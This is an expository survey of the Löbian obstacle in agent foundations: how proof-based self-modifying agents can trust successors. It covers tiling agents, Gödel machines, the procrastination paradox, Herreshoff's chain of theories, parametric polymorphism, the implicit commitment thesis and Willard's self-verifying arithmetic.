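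Without this requirement, the registers pose no problem. The parent simulates the successor, sees it write 2 and 6, and checks the sum and product. But then the parent has done all of the successor's work, which it could not do for a faster or cleverer successor. Programmers routinely prove facts about software without simulating every run, for example by showing that a loop must end because a counter falls at each pass. A parent could approve many successors this way, but only if it already understands their designs, and a successor may later build another agent on principles the parent has never considered. To approve the whole line of successors in advance, the parent needs a general argument that each generation builds only good successors. If the generations act on proofs, that argument again depends on what they prove being true.

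The tiling principle requires that an agent can approve a successor of the same design, which can then approve another, and so on indefinitely. The tower of theories fails this test because the design changes at each step and the steps run out. *A simple model of the Loebstacle* considers a series of agents that share a theory. Each searches PA for proofs about the utility of three options, "Continue", "Quit" and "Explode". The sensible course is to continue indefinitely, but an agent may be unable to prove that continuing is safe, because it cannot rule out that the next agent will find a proof that exploding is worthwhile. PA can refute that claim, but it cannot in general prove that the claim has no proof in PA.

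The naturalistic principle requires an agent to treat itself as part of the world and judge self-modification like any other action. An agent that ignored this principle could have two rules. For an external action, such as opening a valve, it would need a proof that the action meets the goal. For an internal action, such as rewriting its code, it would need only a proof that the new code follows the same two rules. The parent can establish this by reading the code, as in line 1 of the argument about the registers, and no longer needs line 2.

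The two-rule agent depends on a hard-to-draw boundary between itself and everything else. Installing a new processor, for example, makes part of the outside world part of the agent. An agent that may not make some change to its own code could build a machine that makes the change for it, and a successor running on a separate computer would fall under the strict rule even if its code were identical to the parent's. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an action specifies both what the agent does in the world and what state it leaves itself in, so even continuing unchanged is a choice of successor and needs the same kind of justification.

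Extending the lenient rule to all actions would be worse. Suppose an action b is acceptable exactly when it meets the goal or T proves that it is acceptable. If A stands for "b is acceptable", then A ↔ (b meets the goal, or □A). T therefore proves □A → A, and so, by Löb's theorem, proves A. The agent could then accept any action, including writing 1 and 1 in the registers. A behaves like Henkin's sentence, which T proves merely because it expresses its own provability.

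*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that an agent let a second agent think but not act, because delegating an action is harder than accepting another agent's judgement that the action is permitted. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. Such a machine would permanently keep some of its original decision procedure, even if it later found a better one.

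### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed an agent of this kind in 2003. His *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that runs two programs side by side. One is a problem solver that deals with the environment, and the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment and the utility function, and it tests pairs of a replacement program and a proof. The proof must end in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which states that switching to the replacement at a given time yields higher utility than letting the present code keep searching. Once the machine finds such a proof, it runs the replacement, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

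Schmidhuber proves that any such switch is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. The alternative is to keep searching, and the utility of doing so already accounts for every better program the search might still find. A proof that switching is better therefore also shows that waiting for another program isn't worthwhile. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistency is not enough for arbitrary utility functions. If the utility depends on whether a button is ever pressed, a consistent but unsound theory such as PA* can prove a false target theorem.

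Schmidhuber argues that later changes will not be destructive because a proof of the target theorem covers them too. The machine makes its first change only if the change is provably useful given all the later changes it makes possible. He regards this as the main point of the design, since no separate program is needed to supervise how the machine changes itself. But if the replacement will also choose its changes by proof, the machine must establish in advance that changes based on proofs it has not seen will be good. The optimality theorem applies only once a target theorem has been proved, and it does not show that such a proof exists for a replacement of this kind.

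Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine often cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does. They describe a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier whose fallback is to become another suggester-verifier with the same fallback. A Gödel machine that considers switching to another with the same theory cannot prove that theory consistent, so it faces the Löbian obstacle directly.

Another difficulty is that the machine must prove that switching beats keeping its current code, which is itself a Gödel machine. If the theory were inconsistent, that code could accept a proof of anything, and by luck it might accept one in favour of the best possible policy. The present machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that a given action is strictly better than carrying on. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem, which requires only that switching be at least as good. By the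 same reasoning, this would help only with replacements that the machine can prove to be as good as the best policy the old code might happen to adopt.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that a Gödel machine must ignore improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove. He is not troubled by undecidability in general, because the machine can still use the improvements that it can prove useful. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a precise limit of this kind in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They show that no gate that always reaches a decision about a proposed update can accept all improvements and nothing else. Suppose that a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed input and 0 otherwise, and that the present program scores 0. One can write a new program that runs the gate on its own code, outputs 0 if the gate accepts it, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts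 a program that is not an improvement or rejects one that is.

A proof-based gate with a sound theory and a time limit rejects that program and misses an improvement. This may matter little, since few designers would want to install a program written to contradict its own evaluator. The Löbian obstacle affects much more ordinary candidates, and can make the agent refuse a copy of itself with one subroutine made faster, if the copy still acts on proofs in the same theory.

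### Is it enough to check the successor's proof-checker?

A proof-checker is a short program, so the parent can prove that the successor's checker has no mistakes. It can even confirm that the checker is identical to its own. Since the parent acts on whatever its own checker accepts, rejecting the successor's checker seems arbitrary.

A correct checker accepts only proofs in T. This is a fact about lists of formulas, and the parent can use it to establish line 1 of the argument about the registers. Line 2 is the claim that whatever T proves is true, which depends on the axioms, not the checker. For example, the controller that used PA* had a faultless checker but still left the button to a machine that never presses it.

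Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, encountered the same gap when they implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. Inspecting the checker could not justify the principle, so they had to assume that a large cardinal exists, which let them construct a model of the logic inside the logic itself. Everything provable is true in that model, and they then showed how to make φ mean the same inside the model as outside it.

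Using the same checker as its successor doesn't help the parent either, because the parent has never proved that its own checker is reliable. It acts on its proofs because its designer built it to. The designer relied on the soundness of T, but only in reasoning outside T.

*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* proposes that the agent, like its designer, believe that its logic L is sound without being able to prove it in L. This belief would cover proofs in L from any source, including other agents, so the parent could approve a successor that reasons only in L. But if the belief affects what the parent does, the parent acts on L together with the belief, just as an agent at T+1 relies on T together with its reflection principles. A successor of the same design would also act on both, whereas the parent's belief covers only L.

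## Can an agent simply assume that its own proofs are true?

If T is sound, the reflection principles it cannot prove are true, so a designer might give them to the agent as axioms. Adding them produces T+1, but they cover only proofs in T, and the agent now reasons in T+1. To trust the system it uses, the agent needs axioms that cover every proof in that system, including proofs that use the new axioms.

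We can write such axioms using the method that produced the self-referring sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem. A program can contain a description from which it can calculate its own code. A program of this kind can print the axioms of T and, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if the system whose axioms this program prints proves φ, then φ". The printed axioms define a system R. Each of them is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic, and a computer can list them all.

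R is inconsistent, however. Fallenstein and Soares point out that when φ is a contradiction, the new axiom amounts to Con(R), and by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent system of this strength proves its own consistency. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, gives a shorter proof. It uses a Gödel sentence γ for R, with the box standing for provability in R:

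| Line | R proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ ↔ ¬□γ | construction of γ |
| 2 | □γ → ¬γ | from 1 |
| 3 | □γ → γ | axiom of R |
| 4 | ¬□γ | from 2 and 3 |
| 5 | γ | from 1 and 4 |
| 6 | □γ | from 5 by D1 |

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. The argument uses only one of the three derivability conditions, D1, whereas Löb's theorem needs all three. D1 is the rule that if the system proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. As long as D1 holds, a designer could not save R by weakening its ability to reason about proofs.

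A controller that used R could prove "b → goal" for every action b, so its checker would accept a proof that flooding the tank keeps it safe.

A more cautious designer might add a reflection principle for the goal alone. Let B be "the button goes down eventually", and suppose the designer adds to T the single axiom "if this system proves B, then B". By Löb's theorem, the new system proves B, so the axiom has the same effect as adding B itself. The agent can then prove that the button will go down even if no one has arranged for it, so every action, including doing nothing, provably meets the goal.

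### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares show how this kind of trust goes wrong without relying on the details of formal proof. Their agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code.

Suppose the agent trusts its later self and is considering doing nothing now. At the next step it will either press the button, or do nothing because it has found an argument that the button will still get pressed eventually. Since it trusts that argument, it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, so it is fine to do nothing now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

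The same reasoning works in their suggester-verifier design. Pressing has utility 1 and is the fallback action. The utility of waiting is defined as the utility of whatever the same agent does next. To wait, the agent needs a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. From its own code, it can prove that it will next either press or wait after its checker has accepted such a proof. By the self-trust axiom, that proof would be correct. Either way, the next action is at least as good as pressing, so waiting now is too, and the checker accepts the proof. If the agent always waits, the button is never pressed, but the definition still allows waiting to have utility 1, because it only sets the utility of waiting equal to itself.

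The informal argument would fail if there were a deadline. At the last permitted step, the agent could see that waiting means failure, so it would have to press the button. Without a deadline, the agent can always rely on a later step.

The paradox is closely related to Halbach's proof. Let W be the sentence "an agent of this design eventually presses the button", and suppose the agent waits exactly when T proves W. If T proves W, the agent waits at every step, so W is false. If T does not prove W, the agent presses at once, so W is true. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T ⊢ W ↔ ¬□W, and W is a Gödel sentence for T. If T is consistent, it does not prove W, so the agent presses at the first step. If T also contained its own reflection principle for W, lines 3 to 5 of the table would yield a proof of W, and the agent would wait forever.

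This version assumes the agent can tell whether a proof exists at all. A real agent has to stop searching at some limit. T can then prove W by checking that no proof within the limit ends in W, but that proof is too long for the agent to find.

With plain ZFC, the agent in the paradox cannot justify waiting, so it falls back on pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". Without the missing reflection principle, the agent cannot approve a harmless copy of itself, but it also cannot rely on that copy forever. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Versions of the paradox had already caused trouble for two attempts to avoid the obstacle, one of which used probabilities instead of proofs.

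ZFC's success here depends on the fallback. If the fallback were to do nothing, waiting would need no proof, and the agent would press only if its suggester happened to propose pressing.

### Two repairs that fail

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered placing the trust somewhere other than in the axioms of a single theory, for example in a rule for acting that refers to itself. A rule that accepts any action T proves acceptable would permit every action, as with the registers. A more plausible rule accepts an action if T proves that the action either meets the goal or is followed only by acceptable actions.

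This rule accepts everything too. Let A be the sentence "every action is acceptable", and suppose that T proves A. Then for any action b, T proves that only acceptable actions can follow b. Every action is therefore acceptable under the rule, so A is true. T can carry out this argument, so T ⊢ □A → A, and by Löb's theorem T proves A. The agent may then flood the tank, because T proves that everything it does afterwards will be acceptable.

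The other option is an endless chain of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent that moves down the tower T+1, T+2 and so on eventually reaches the bottom, but this chain has no last theory. Each Tₙ consists of T and the reflection principles for Tₙ₊₁. A single program can print the axioms of Tₙ for any n, because it can refer to its own output for n+1. No theory in the chain has axioms about its own proofs, so the agent could apparently approve successors forever.

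Gödel's second theorem still rules the chain out. Let E be the sentence "at least one theory in the chain is consistent". Every Tₙ proves that the next theory is consistent, so every Tₙ proves E. Now consider T with E added as an axiom. This theory can reason as follows:

1. By E, some Tₙ is consistent.
2. That Tₙ contains T and proves E, so it proves everything that T with E proves.
3. Therefore T with E is consistent.

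The theory has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and T must refute E. This means T proves that every theory in the chain is inconsistent. Since T₀ contains T, it proves that T₁ is inconsistent, but it also proves that T₁ is consistent. T₀ is therefore inconsistent, and the same argument applies to every other theory in the chain. Step 2 requires T to prove a general fact about all the theories at once, and more careful constructions avoid the inconsistency by ensuring that T cannot prove that fact.

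### Trust held outside the theory

*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* argues that the agent should not try to encode its trust in its own proofs as axioms. A logic consists of symbols and rules. To use it, an agent also needs an interpretation that connects the symbols to things in its environment, and soundness is a claim about that connection. For example, a chess program whose rules leave out castling may follow those rules perfectly and still draw false conclusions about a game. The post compares this to Hume's problem of induction, since no agent can prove by logic alone that its reasoning applies to the world.

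Yet an agent that acts on its conclusions already relies on them being true, so according to the post, every such agent believes its logic is sound. If experience showed that the conclusions were unreliable, the agent could revise its logic or its interpretation.

The argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that Löb's theorem makes it irrational to act on a proof. But the parent's trust in L must also lead it to build a successor whose proofs it has not seen. A commenter under the post asked what the agent would do differently because of its belief. If the belief doesn't affect the decision, the parent still refuses to build the successor. If it does, the parent is in the same position as an agent at T+1, and cannot trust a successor that shares its belief. To cover such a successor, the belief would have to be "L together with this very belief is sound", which leads back to the inconsistent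 system R.

The post's author answered that parent and successor could both hold the belief while accepting only proofs in L, and that whether the successor acts as promised is a separate question. But building the successor is an action, and the parent cannot take it if doing so requires a proof in L. If the parent may also rely on its belief, it can justify actions that a successor restricted to L cannot. The commenter later conceded that they had insisted too rigidly on one definition of trust, but the exchange produced no agent design that avoids the problem.

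A designer could turn the belief into a rule that always lets the agent hand over, without proof, to a successor that follows the same rules. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the rule is not an axiom of any theory. But the rule also lets each agent hand over to the next forever, so the button could never be pressed even though T is sound and no agent in the line ever accepts a proof of anything false.

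### Reasoners who know what they believe

The logician Raymond Smullyan treated the same problem as one about belief. In a 1986 paper, quoted in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024), he described a parallel between logicians who believe propositions and mathematical systems that prove them. The box then stands for "the reasoner believes", and a Gödel sentence becomes "the reasoner does not believe this sentence".

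The derivability conditions have natural counterparts for a reasoner's beliefs. She believes the theorems of her logic, believes what follows from her other beliefs, and, whenever she believes something, believes that she believes it. If she can also reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies to her. Suppose she believes "if I believe that I will pass the exam, then I will pass". She will then believe that she will pass, whether or not she has studied. If she believed of every sentence that it is true if she believes it, she would believe every sentence.

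Smullyan called a reasoner modest if she is confident that a particular belief is accurate only when she has a good reason for it, such as a proof. A consistent theory is modest in the same sense, since it proves the reflection principle for a sentence only when it proves the sentence.

Ahrenbach argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief describe reasoners who are not modest, and therefore conflict with Löb's theorem. In S5, the usual logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent that does not know something knows that it does not. These axioms imply positive introspection, which means that an agent that knows something knows that it knows it. If the logic also has self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows, and the agent knows everything. The usual logic of belief, KD45, includes positive introspection and an axiom that an agent's beliefs are never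 contradictory. The agent then believes that its beliefs are consistent, and by Löb's theorem it believes a contradiction.

Defenders of these logics could exclude self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people understand such sentences, and that game theorists already use one when they define common knowledge as "φ, and everybody knows this sentence". This example doesn't fully support his reply, because the sentence refers to itself only positively, and S5 remains consistent when common knowledge is added. The Löb sentence causes trouble because it refers to itself in the "if" part of a conditional.

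His own proposal is two logics that he calls Löb-safe. Both give up positive introspection, the counterpart of D3, for knowledge and for belief. They keep the axioms that knowledge is true and that beliefs are consistent, and differ in one further axiom about belief:

- **Reasonable Belief:** an agent believes φ only if its beliefs leave open that it knows φ.
- **Supported Belief:** an agent believes φ only if its knowledge leaves open that it knows φ.

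Supported Belief is the weaker of the two. Ahrenbach rejects a stronger axiom, under which an agent that believes φ also believes that it knows φ, because that axiom would restore positive introspection for belief.

Giving up positive introspection (D3) blocks the derivation of Löb's theorem but not Halbach's six-line proof, which doesn't use it. Let γ be the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence", and let the box stand for knowledge. Line 3 is then the axiom that whatever is known is true, and line 6 uses the rule that the agent knows every theorem of the logic. Both of Ahrenbach's logics contain this axiom and rule, so adding γ, one of the reflective sentences he wants to allow, makes them inconsistent. The argument doesn't apply to the belief operator, because neither logic implies that every belief is true. To avoid the inconsistency for knowledge too, he would have to weaken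 either the axiom or the rule. He mentions weakening the axiom but leaves it for future work.

A proof-based agent cannot drop D3 as Ahrenbach does. When the box means provability in PA or a stronger theory, D3 is a theorem, so a designer cannot remove it without changing what counts as a proof for the agent.

### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

Mathematicians who accept PA usually also accept that PA is consistent, although PA does not prove it. According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts a theory is thereby committed to further statements that the theory does not prove, such as its consistency or its reflection principles. The idea goes back to work on towers of theories like T+1 and T+2. Halbach quotes Solomon Feferman, who wrote in 1991 that the acceptability of the larger systems is implicit in acceptance of the first.

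Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) defends a version of the thesis about certainty. A person is mathematically certain of a statement if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Suppose she is certain of a theory's axioms, given in a form she understands, but not of the reflection principle "if φ is provable, then φ". Then there must be a mathematically plausible situation in which φ is provable from the axioms but does not hold. At least one axiom would have to fail in that situation, and her certainty about the axioms rules that out. So she is also in a position to be certain of the reflection principle. Brauer gives the axioms of Q as an example of a theory beyond mathematical doubt.

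The argument's first premise is that whatever follows from certain statements is itself certain. Its second is that it is certain that if the axioms hold and φ is provable from them, then φ. Brauer takes the second as obvious, but it contains most of what he wants to establish. For a theory with finitely many axioms, this premise is a single sentence in the theory's own language. The theory proves its axioms, so within the theory the premise is equivalent to □φ → φ. So where Löb's theorem applies, the theory can prove the premise only if it proves φ. A person may well be entitled to the premise, but she does not get it from the axioms alone.

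Brauer also doubts that his argument extends to theories that are merely well justified. Justification would be a very demanding notion if it carried through proofs the way certainty does. Nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, because they would then also be justified in believing 0 = 1.

*A theory of implicit commitment* (2022) supports the thesis by a different method. It sets out axioms for the minimal commitments of someone who accepts a mathematical theory. The axioms imply that these commitments include the uniform reflection principle, the same principle that T+1 adds to T.

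The best-known objection comes from Walter Dean, who argues that some theories are epistemically stable, meaning that the reasons for accepting them do not support anything stronger. His examples are William Tait's account of finitism, which allows only reasoning about finite objects, and Daniel Isaacson's view that PA has a special status among theories of arithmetic. Someone who accepts PA for Isaacson's reasons would have no grounds for Con(PA). *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* also finds such positions incompatible with the thesis, if the thesis is about reflection principles. Brauer replies that Tait's finitist cannot recognise any general description of his theory as one he accepts, so the thesis does not apply to him. He concedes that Isaacson's view refutes the fully general thesis, but defends a slightly weaker one.

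Halbach also objects that the thesis can commit people to too much. The theory PA* is consistent but unsound, and it proves its own inconsistency, so anyone who accepted PA* and took on the supposed commitment would have to accept every sentence. Limiting the thesis to sound theories would exclude PA*, but Halbach rejects this fix because people must be able to tell whether the thesis applies to the theory they accept.

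PA* is an unreasonable theory, so Halbach also looks for a reasonable one. He takes PA and adds a truth predicate that respects "not", "and" and "for every", and that also applies to sentences about truth. The resulting theory proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. He then adds the principle that everything provable in this theory is true, adds the same principle for the enlarged theory, and so on. After any finite number of rounds, all the arithmetical theorems are true. The union of all these theories is ω-inconsistent, like PA*, and one more round makes it inconsistent. The tower of theories above PA has neither problem, because its axioms concern only arithmetic. Halbach is still looking for natural theories that become inconsistent only after many rounds of adding ordinary reflection principles.

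He himself suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". In his view, people who accept a theory quickly come to accept a structure that it describes, or a theory of truth for it. They use these to prove informally that the theory is sound, then forget that they have used more than the original theory. If he is right, a designer who trusts PA has resources that a PA-based agent lacks, and the agent does not acquire them just by using PA.

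Even if Brauer is right, the commitment leads from T to T with its reflection principles, and from there to a still stronger theory, but never to a theory that includes its own reflection principles. Brauer draws a related conclusion, that nobody can be mathematically certain that a list of axioms printed by a computer yields exactly the sentences that are mathematically certain. A person can move to the next theory whenever she notices the commitment, but an agent whose code fixes T must first change its code, and it needs a proof in T to do that.

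## Which formal systems come closest to trusting themselves, and what do they give up?

By Löb's theorem, no consistent theory that contains PA can include all of its own reflection principles. Some consistent systems do trust a closely related system, or trust themselves in a restricted way, but their designers always have to give something up. Some accept false axioms, and others do without ordinary multiplication.

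### An endless chain with an escape clause

The naive chain, in which every theory trusts the next unconditionally, is inconsistent. Marcello Herreshoff made the trust conditional, in a construction that he and Yudkowsky included in their paper on tiling agents. Each theory Tₙ in his chain consists of PA and, for every formula φ, the following axiom:

> If n does not code a proof of ⊥ in ZF, then (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

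ZF is the set theory ZFC without the axiom of choice. If ZF is consistent, no number codes a proof of ⊥ in ZF. Tₙ can then confirm by calculation that n does not code one, so it can drop the condition and prove every reflection principle for Tₙ₊₁.

The definition is circular, because each theory's axioms mention the next theory and the chain has no end. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that such definitions have exactly one solution. Gödel's coding method supplies a solution. To prove uniqueness, they take any two solutions and show in PA that if PA proves them equivalent, then they are equivalent. By Löb's theorem, PA proves them equivalent. The result also quickly refutes the naive chain, because a chain of inconsistent theories fits its definition and must therefore be the only solution.

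Herreshoff's chain escapes this fate if ZF is consistent. The argument, which a comment under *Waterfall Truth Predicates* credits to Jacob Hilton, starts inside ZF:

1. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let N be the smallest number that codes a proof of ⊥ in ZF.
2. The condition fails at N, so the extra axioms of T_N hold trivially. T_N is then no stronger than PA, and all its theorems are true.
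3. The theory before T_N adds only reflection principles for T_N, which are true, so it is sound as well. The same goes for each earlier theory, back to T₀.

ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, a finite calculation could confirm it, so ZF would prove that T₀ is inconsistent and hence that ZF itself is consistent. A consistent ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so T₀ is consistent. T₀ also proves that T₁ is consistent. This is a universal statement, and a consistent theory proves no false universal statements, so T₁ is consistent too. The same argument applies to each later theory in the chain.

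Albert Visser devised an equivalent construction. *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reproduces it with a slightly different condition: Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and otherwise Tₙ is just a weak base theory.

A parent that uses T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂, and so on without end, for any goal. Every theory in the chain is at least as strong as PA, but each also proves that ZF is inconsistent, which is false if ZF is consistent. To see why they prove this, let C be Con(ZF), and let E be the sentence "for some n, Tₙ with C added is consistent".

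1. C says that no number codes a contradiction in ZF, so Tₙ with C proves all the reflection principles for Tₙ₊₁. One of them is "if Tₙ₊₁ proves not-C, then not-C". Since Tₙ with C also has C, it proves that Tₙ₊₁ does not prove not-C. In other words, it proves that Tₙ₊₁ with C is consistent, and so it proves E.
2. PA can carry out step 1 for all n at once. The argument that ruled out the naive chain therefore applies to the theories Tₙ with C, and PA refutes E.
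3. This means that PA proves, for every n, that Tₙ with C is inconsistent. PA is sound, so every Tₙ does prove not-C.

Each Tₙ thus resembles PA*, the consistent but unsound theory. Tₙ proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, but it can also prove, for any given number, that that number does not.

The falsehood brings back the procrastination paradox. Let W be "some agent in the line presses the button", and suppose that the nth agent uses Tₙ and waits exactly when Tₙ proves W. Tₙ proves that some later number N codes a contradiction in ZF, which would make T_N equivalent to PA. If the Nth agent presses, W is true. If it waits, then T_N proves W, so PA does too, and Tₙ trusts PA because it trusts Tₙ₊₁, which contains PA. W follows in both cases, so Tₙ proves W. This holds for every n, so every agent waits. No such N exists, and the button is never pressed.

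A cleverer condition would not remove the problem. A theory is 2-consistent if it is compatible with all true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y pass a given check". Łełyk and Walsh cite a theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh that no program can list an endless chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. Sound theories are 2-consistent, and a theory with full reflection for the next one proves that the next one is 2-consistent. So if a program can list an endless chain with full reflection, the theories in it cannot all be sound. Łełyk and Walsh do construct endless chains of 2-consistent theories that each prove the 2-consistency of the next, but no program can compute these chains, and an agent needs a program to determine which theory its successor will use. The theories in a computable chain can all be sound if each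 has reflection for the next only on universal conditions.

*Waterfall Truth Predicates* applies the same workaround to truth. It adds an infinite series of truth predicates to the language of arithmetic, each of which applies only to sentences that use later predicates. The resulting theory disproves each sentence in Yablo's paradox, an infinite list in which every sentence states that all the later ones are false. But if all the sentences are false, then each one is also true, because the later ones are false. The post concludes that the theory is unsound even if it is consistent.

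### One theory with an unknown number in it

Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets parent and successor use exactly the same theory. The name comes from programming, where it describes code that works the same way for every type of data. Here the theory works the same way for every value of a number κ (the Greek letter kappa). T_κ consists of PA with the constant κ added to its language, and an axiom for each formula φ:

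> If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The axioms do not fix the value of κ. Like the axioms of the inconsistent system R, they refer to their own theory, but their conclusion is slightly weaker than the sentence that T_κ proves.

That difference is enough to make the theory sound, in that all its theorems are true whichever ordinary number κ stands for. The proof is by induction. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so the new axioms hold trivially and all the theorems are true. Now suppose that all the theorems are true when κ is n, and let κ be n + 1. Each new axiom then means that if T_κ proves φ(κ), φ holds of n. It does, because φ(κ) is a theorem and all theorems are true when κ is n. The new axioms are therefore true when κ is n + 1, and so are the theorems that follow from them.

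The controller can use T_κ for the tank. Suppose that it takes an action only after proving in T_κ that the tank will not overflow for κ steps, counting the current one. It considers a successor that takes over at the next step, follows the same rule, and otherwise leaves the valve shut. The parent can show that building it is safe:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0 and the successor acts, T_κ proves that the tank is safe for κ steps from the next step on. By the axiom, it is safe for κ − 1 steps from then on.
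3. The parent checks the current step itself. Together with the successor's κ − 1 steps, this makes κ steps.

The successor can use the same argument to approve another agent of its kind, so the design tiles. An agent using T_κ also approves a valve program like the one the checker wrongly rejected earlier. This program floods the tank if it finds a contradiction in the agent's own theory. Substituting ⊥ for φ in the new axiom gives "if κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent." So either κ is 0 and there is nothing to prove, or T_κ is consistent and the program never floods the tank.

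A designer can go further and conclude that the tank never overflows, because a theorem that the tank is safe for κ steps is true for every value of κ. The agent cannot conclude this merely from the fact that T_κ has such a theorem. If it could do so in general, it would have a reflection principle for every sentence that doesn't mention κ, and by Löb's theorem it would prove every such sentence.

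For the same reason, T_κ cannot prove even that κ > 0. All its theorems hold when κ is 0, but "κ > 0" does not. If "κ > 0" were an axiom of the system, the system could prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent.

The agent also needs a goal that it can cut off after κ steps, such as "the tank never overflows" rather than "the button goes down eventually." T_κ trusts its own proofs about the button only if κ > 0, so a parent cannot approve a successor that might rely on such a proof, though it also cannot justify waiting forever.

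Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had a more philosophical doubt about what an agent that believed this theory would believe. It would plan for κ steps without ever learning what κ was, and would hand over to a successor whose plans ended one step later than its own. Nobody designing an agent from scratch would give it that goal. The mathematician Nik Weaver nevertheless said in a 2014 interview, *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, that he preferred parametric polymorphism to the other approaches then available. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employed Fallenstein, published the interview.

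Fallenstein and Kumar carried the idea over to HOL, the logic of HOL4. Kumar had already shown that HOL contains a model of itself if it contains a model of set theory. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), he and Fallenstein then obtained the model of set theory from a simpler axiom. One large cardinal is enough for their basic reflection principle. Implementing model polymorphism, their version for self-replacing agents, required them to assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. HOL can't prove that these cardinals exist, so the designer has to add strong axioms.

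### Arithmetic without multiplication

Stephen Kleene showed how to add to any list of axioms a further axiom, "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one". Adding it to PA makes the theory inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, keeps the axiom and weakens the arithmetic enough to make the system consistent.

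Willard's systems replace addition and multiplication with subtraction, division and five other functions, none of which ever gives a result larger than its largest input. For example, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 5 − 3 = 2. Willard starts from a theory A, such as PA, and gives the new system all of A's universal theorems, rewritten in this way. The system has a name for each number, and one version, ISREF(A), proves that 8 comes after 7 and that 9 comes after 8, but it does not prove that every number has a next one.

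ISREF(A) also has an axiom about its own proofs for each sentence ψ:

> If p codes a proof of ψ in this system, and x is larger than every number named in that proof, then ψ holds among the numbers below x.

ψ "holds among the numbers below x" if it is true when "for every number" and "there is a number" in ψ refer only to numbers below x. A suitable x always exists because the code of a proof is larger than any number named in the proof. When ψ is 0 = 1, the system concludes that 0 = 1 has no proof.

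Willard proves consistency by contradiction, using a smallest counterexample. Suppose that one of these axioms is false. Then for some x, the system can prove, using only names of numbers below x, a sentence ψ that is false among those numbers. Take the smallest such x, and consider a miniature world containing only the numbers below it. The rules of logic preserve truth there too, so some axiom in the proof of ψ must be false there. It cannot be one of the universal sentences taken from A, because a true universal sentence stays true when numbers are removed, and the seven functions never lead out of the miniature world. So it must be one of the axioms about proofs, but that requires another counterexample with a number y below x, which contradicts the choice of x as the smallest. The axioms are therefore all true if A's universal theorems are, and those are true if A is consistent.

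Willard's system proves the full reflection principle, "if ψ is provable, then ψ", for existential sentences in its own language. For other sentences it proves a restricted version, in which "for every number" covers only the numbers up to some x that has larger numbers above it. PA can't prove the reflection principle even for 2 + 2 = 5. Löb's proof does not apply to Willard's systems because they do not meet the derivability conditions. D3, for example, requires a system to turn any proof into a much longer proof that the first one exists, and a system without growing functions can't show that there is a number large enough to code the longer proof.

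Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, sorts such systems by the operations their axioms guarantee for all numbers. Some results concern only tableau proofs, which break the negation of the desired conclusion into parts until every branch ends in a contradiction. Tableau proofs cannot use lemmas as ordinary proofs do.

| Operations guaranteed for all numbers | What the system can prove about its own consistency |
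|---|---|
| None, not even adding one | Some systems prove it for ordinary proofs |
| Adding one, and addition | Some prove it for tableau proofs, essentially none for ordinary proofs |
| Adding one, addition and multiplication | No natural system proves it even for tableau proofs |

Systems like Willard's can't be improved much. Pavel Pudlák showed that no consistent extension of Q can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs, and Robert Solovay extended this to systems that guarantee only the operation of adding one. Willard showed that systems like his cannot have the full reflection principle for all universal sentences, even if they guarantee none of the three operations.

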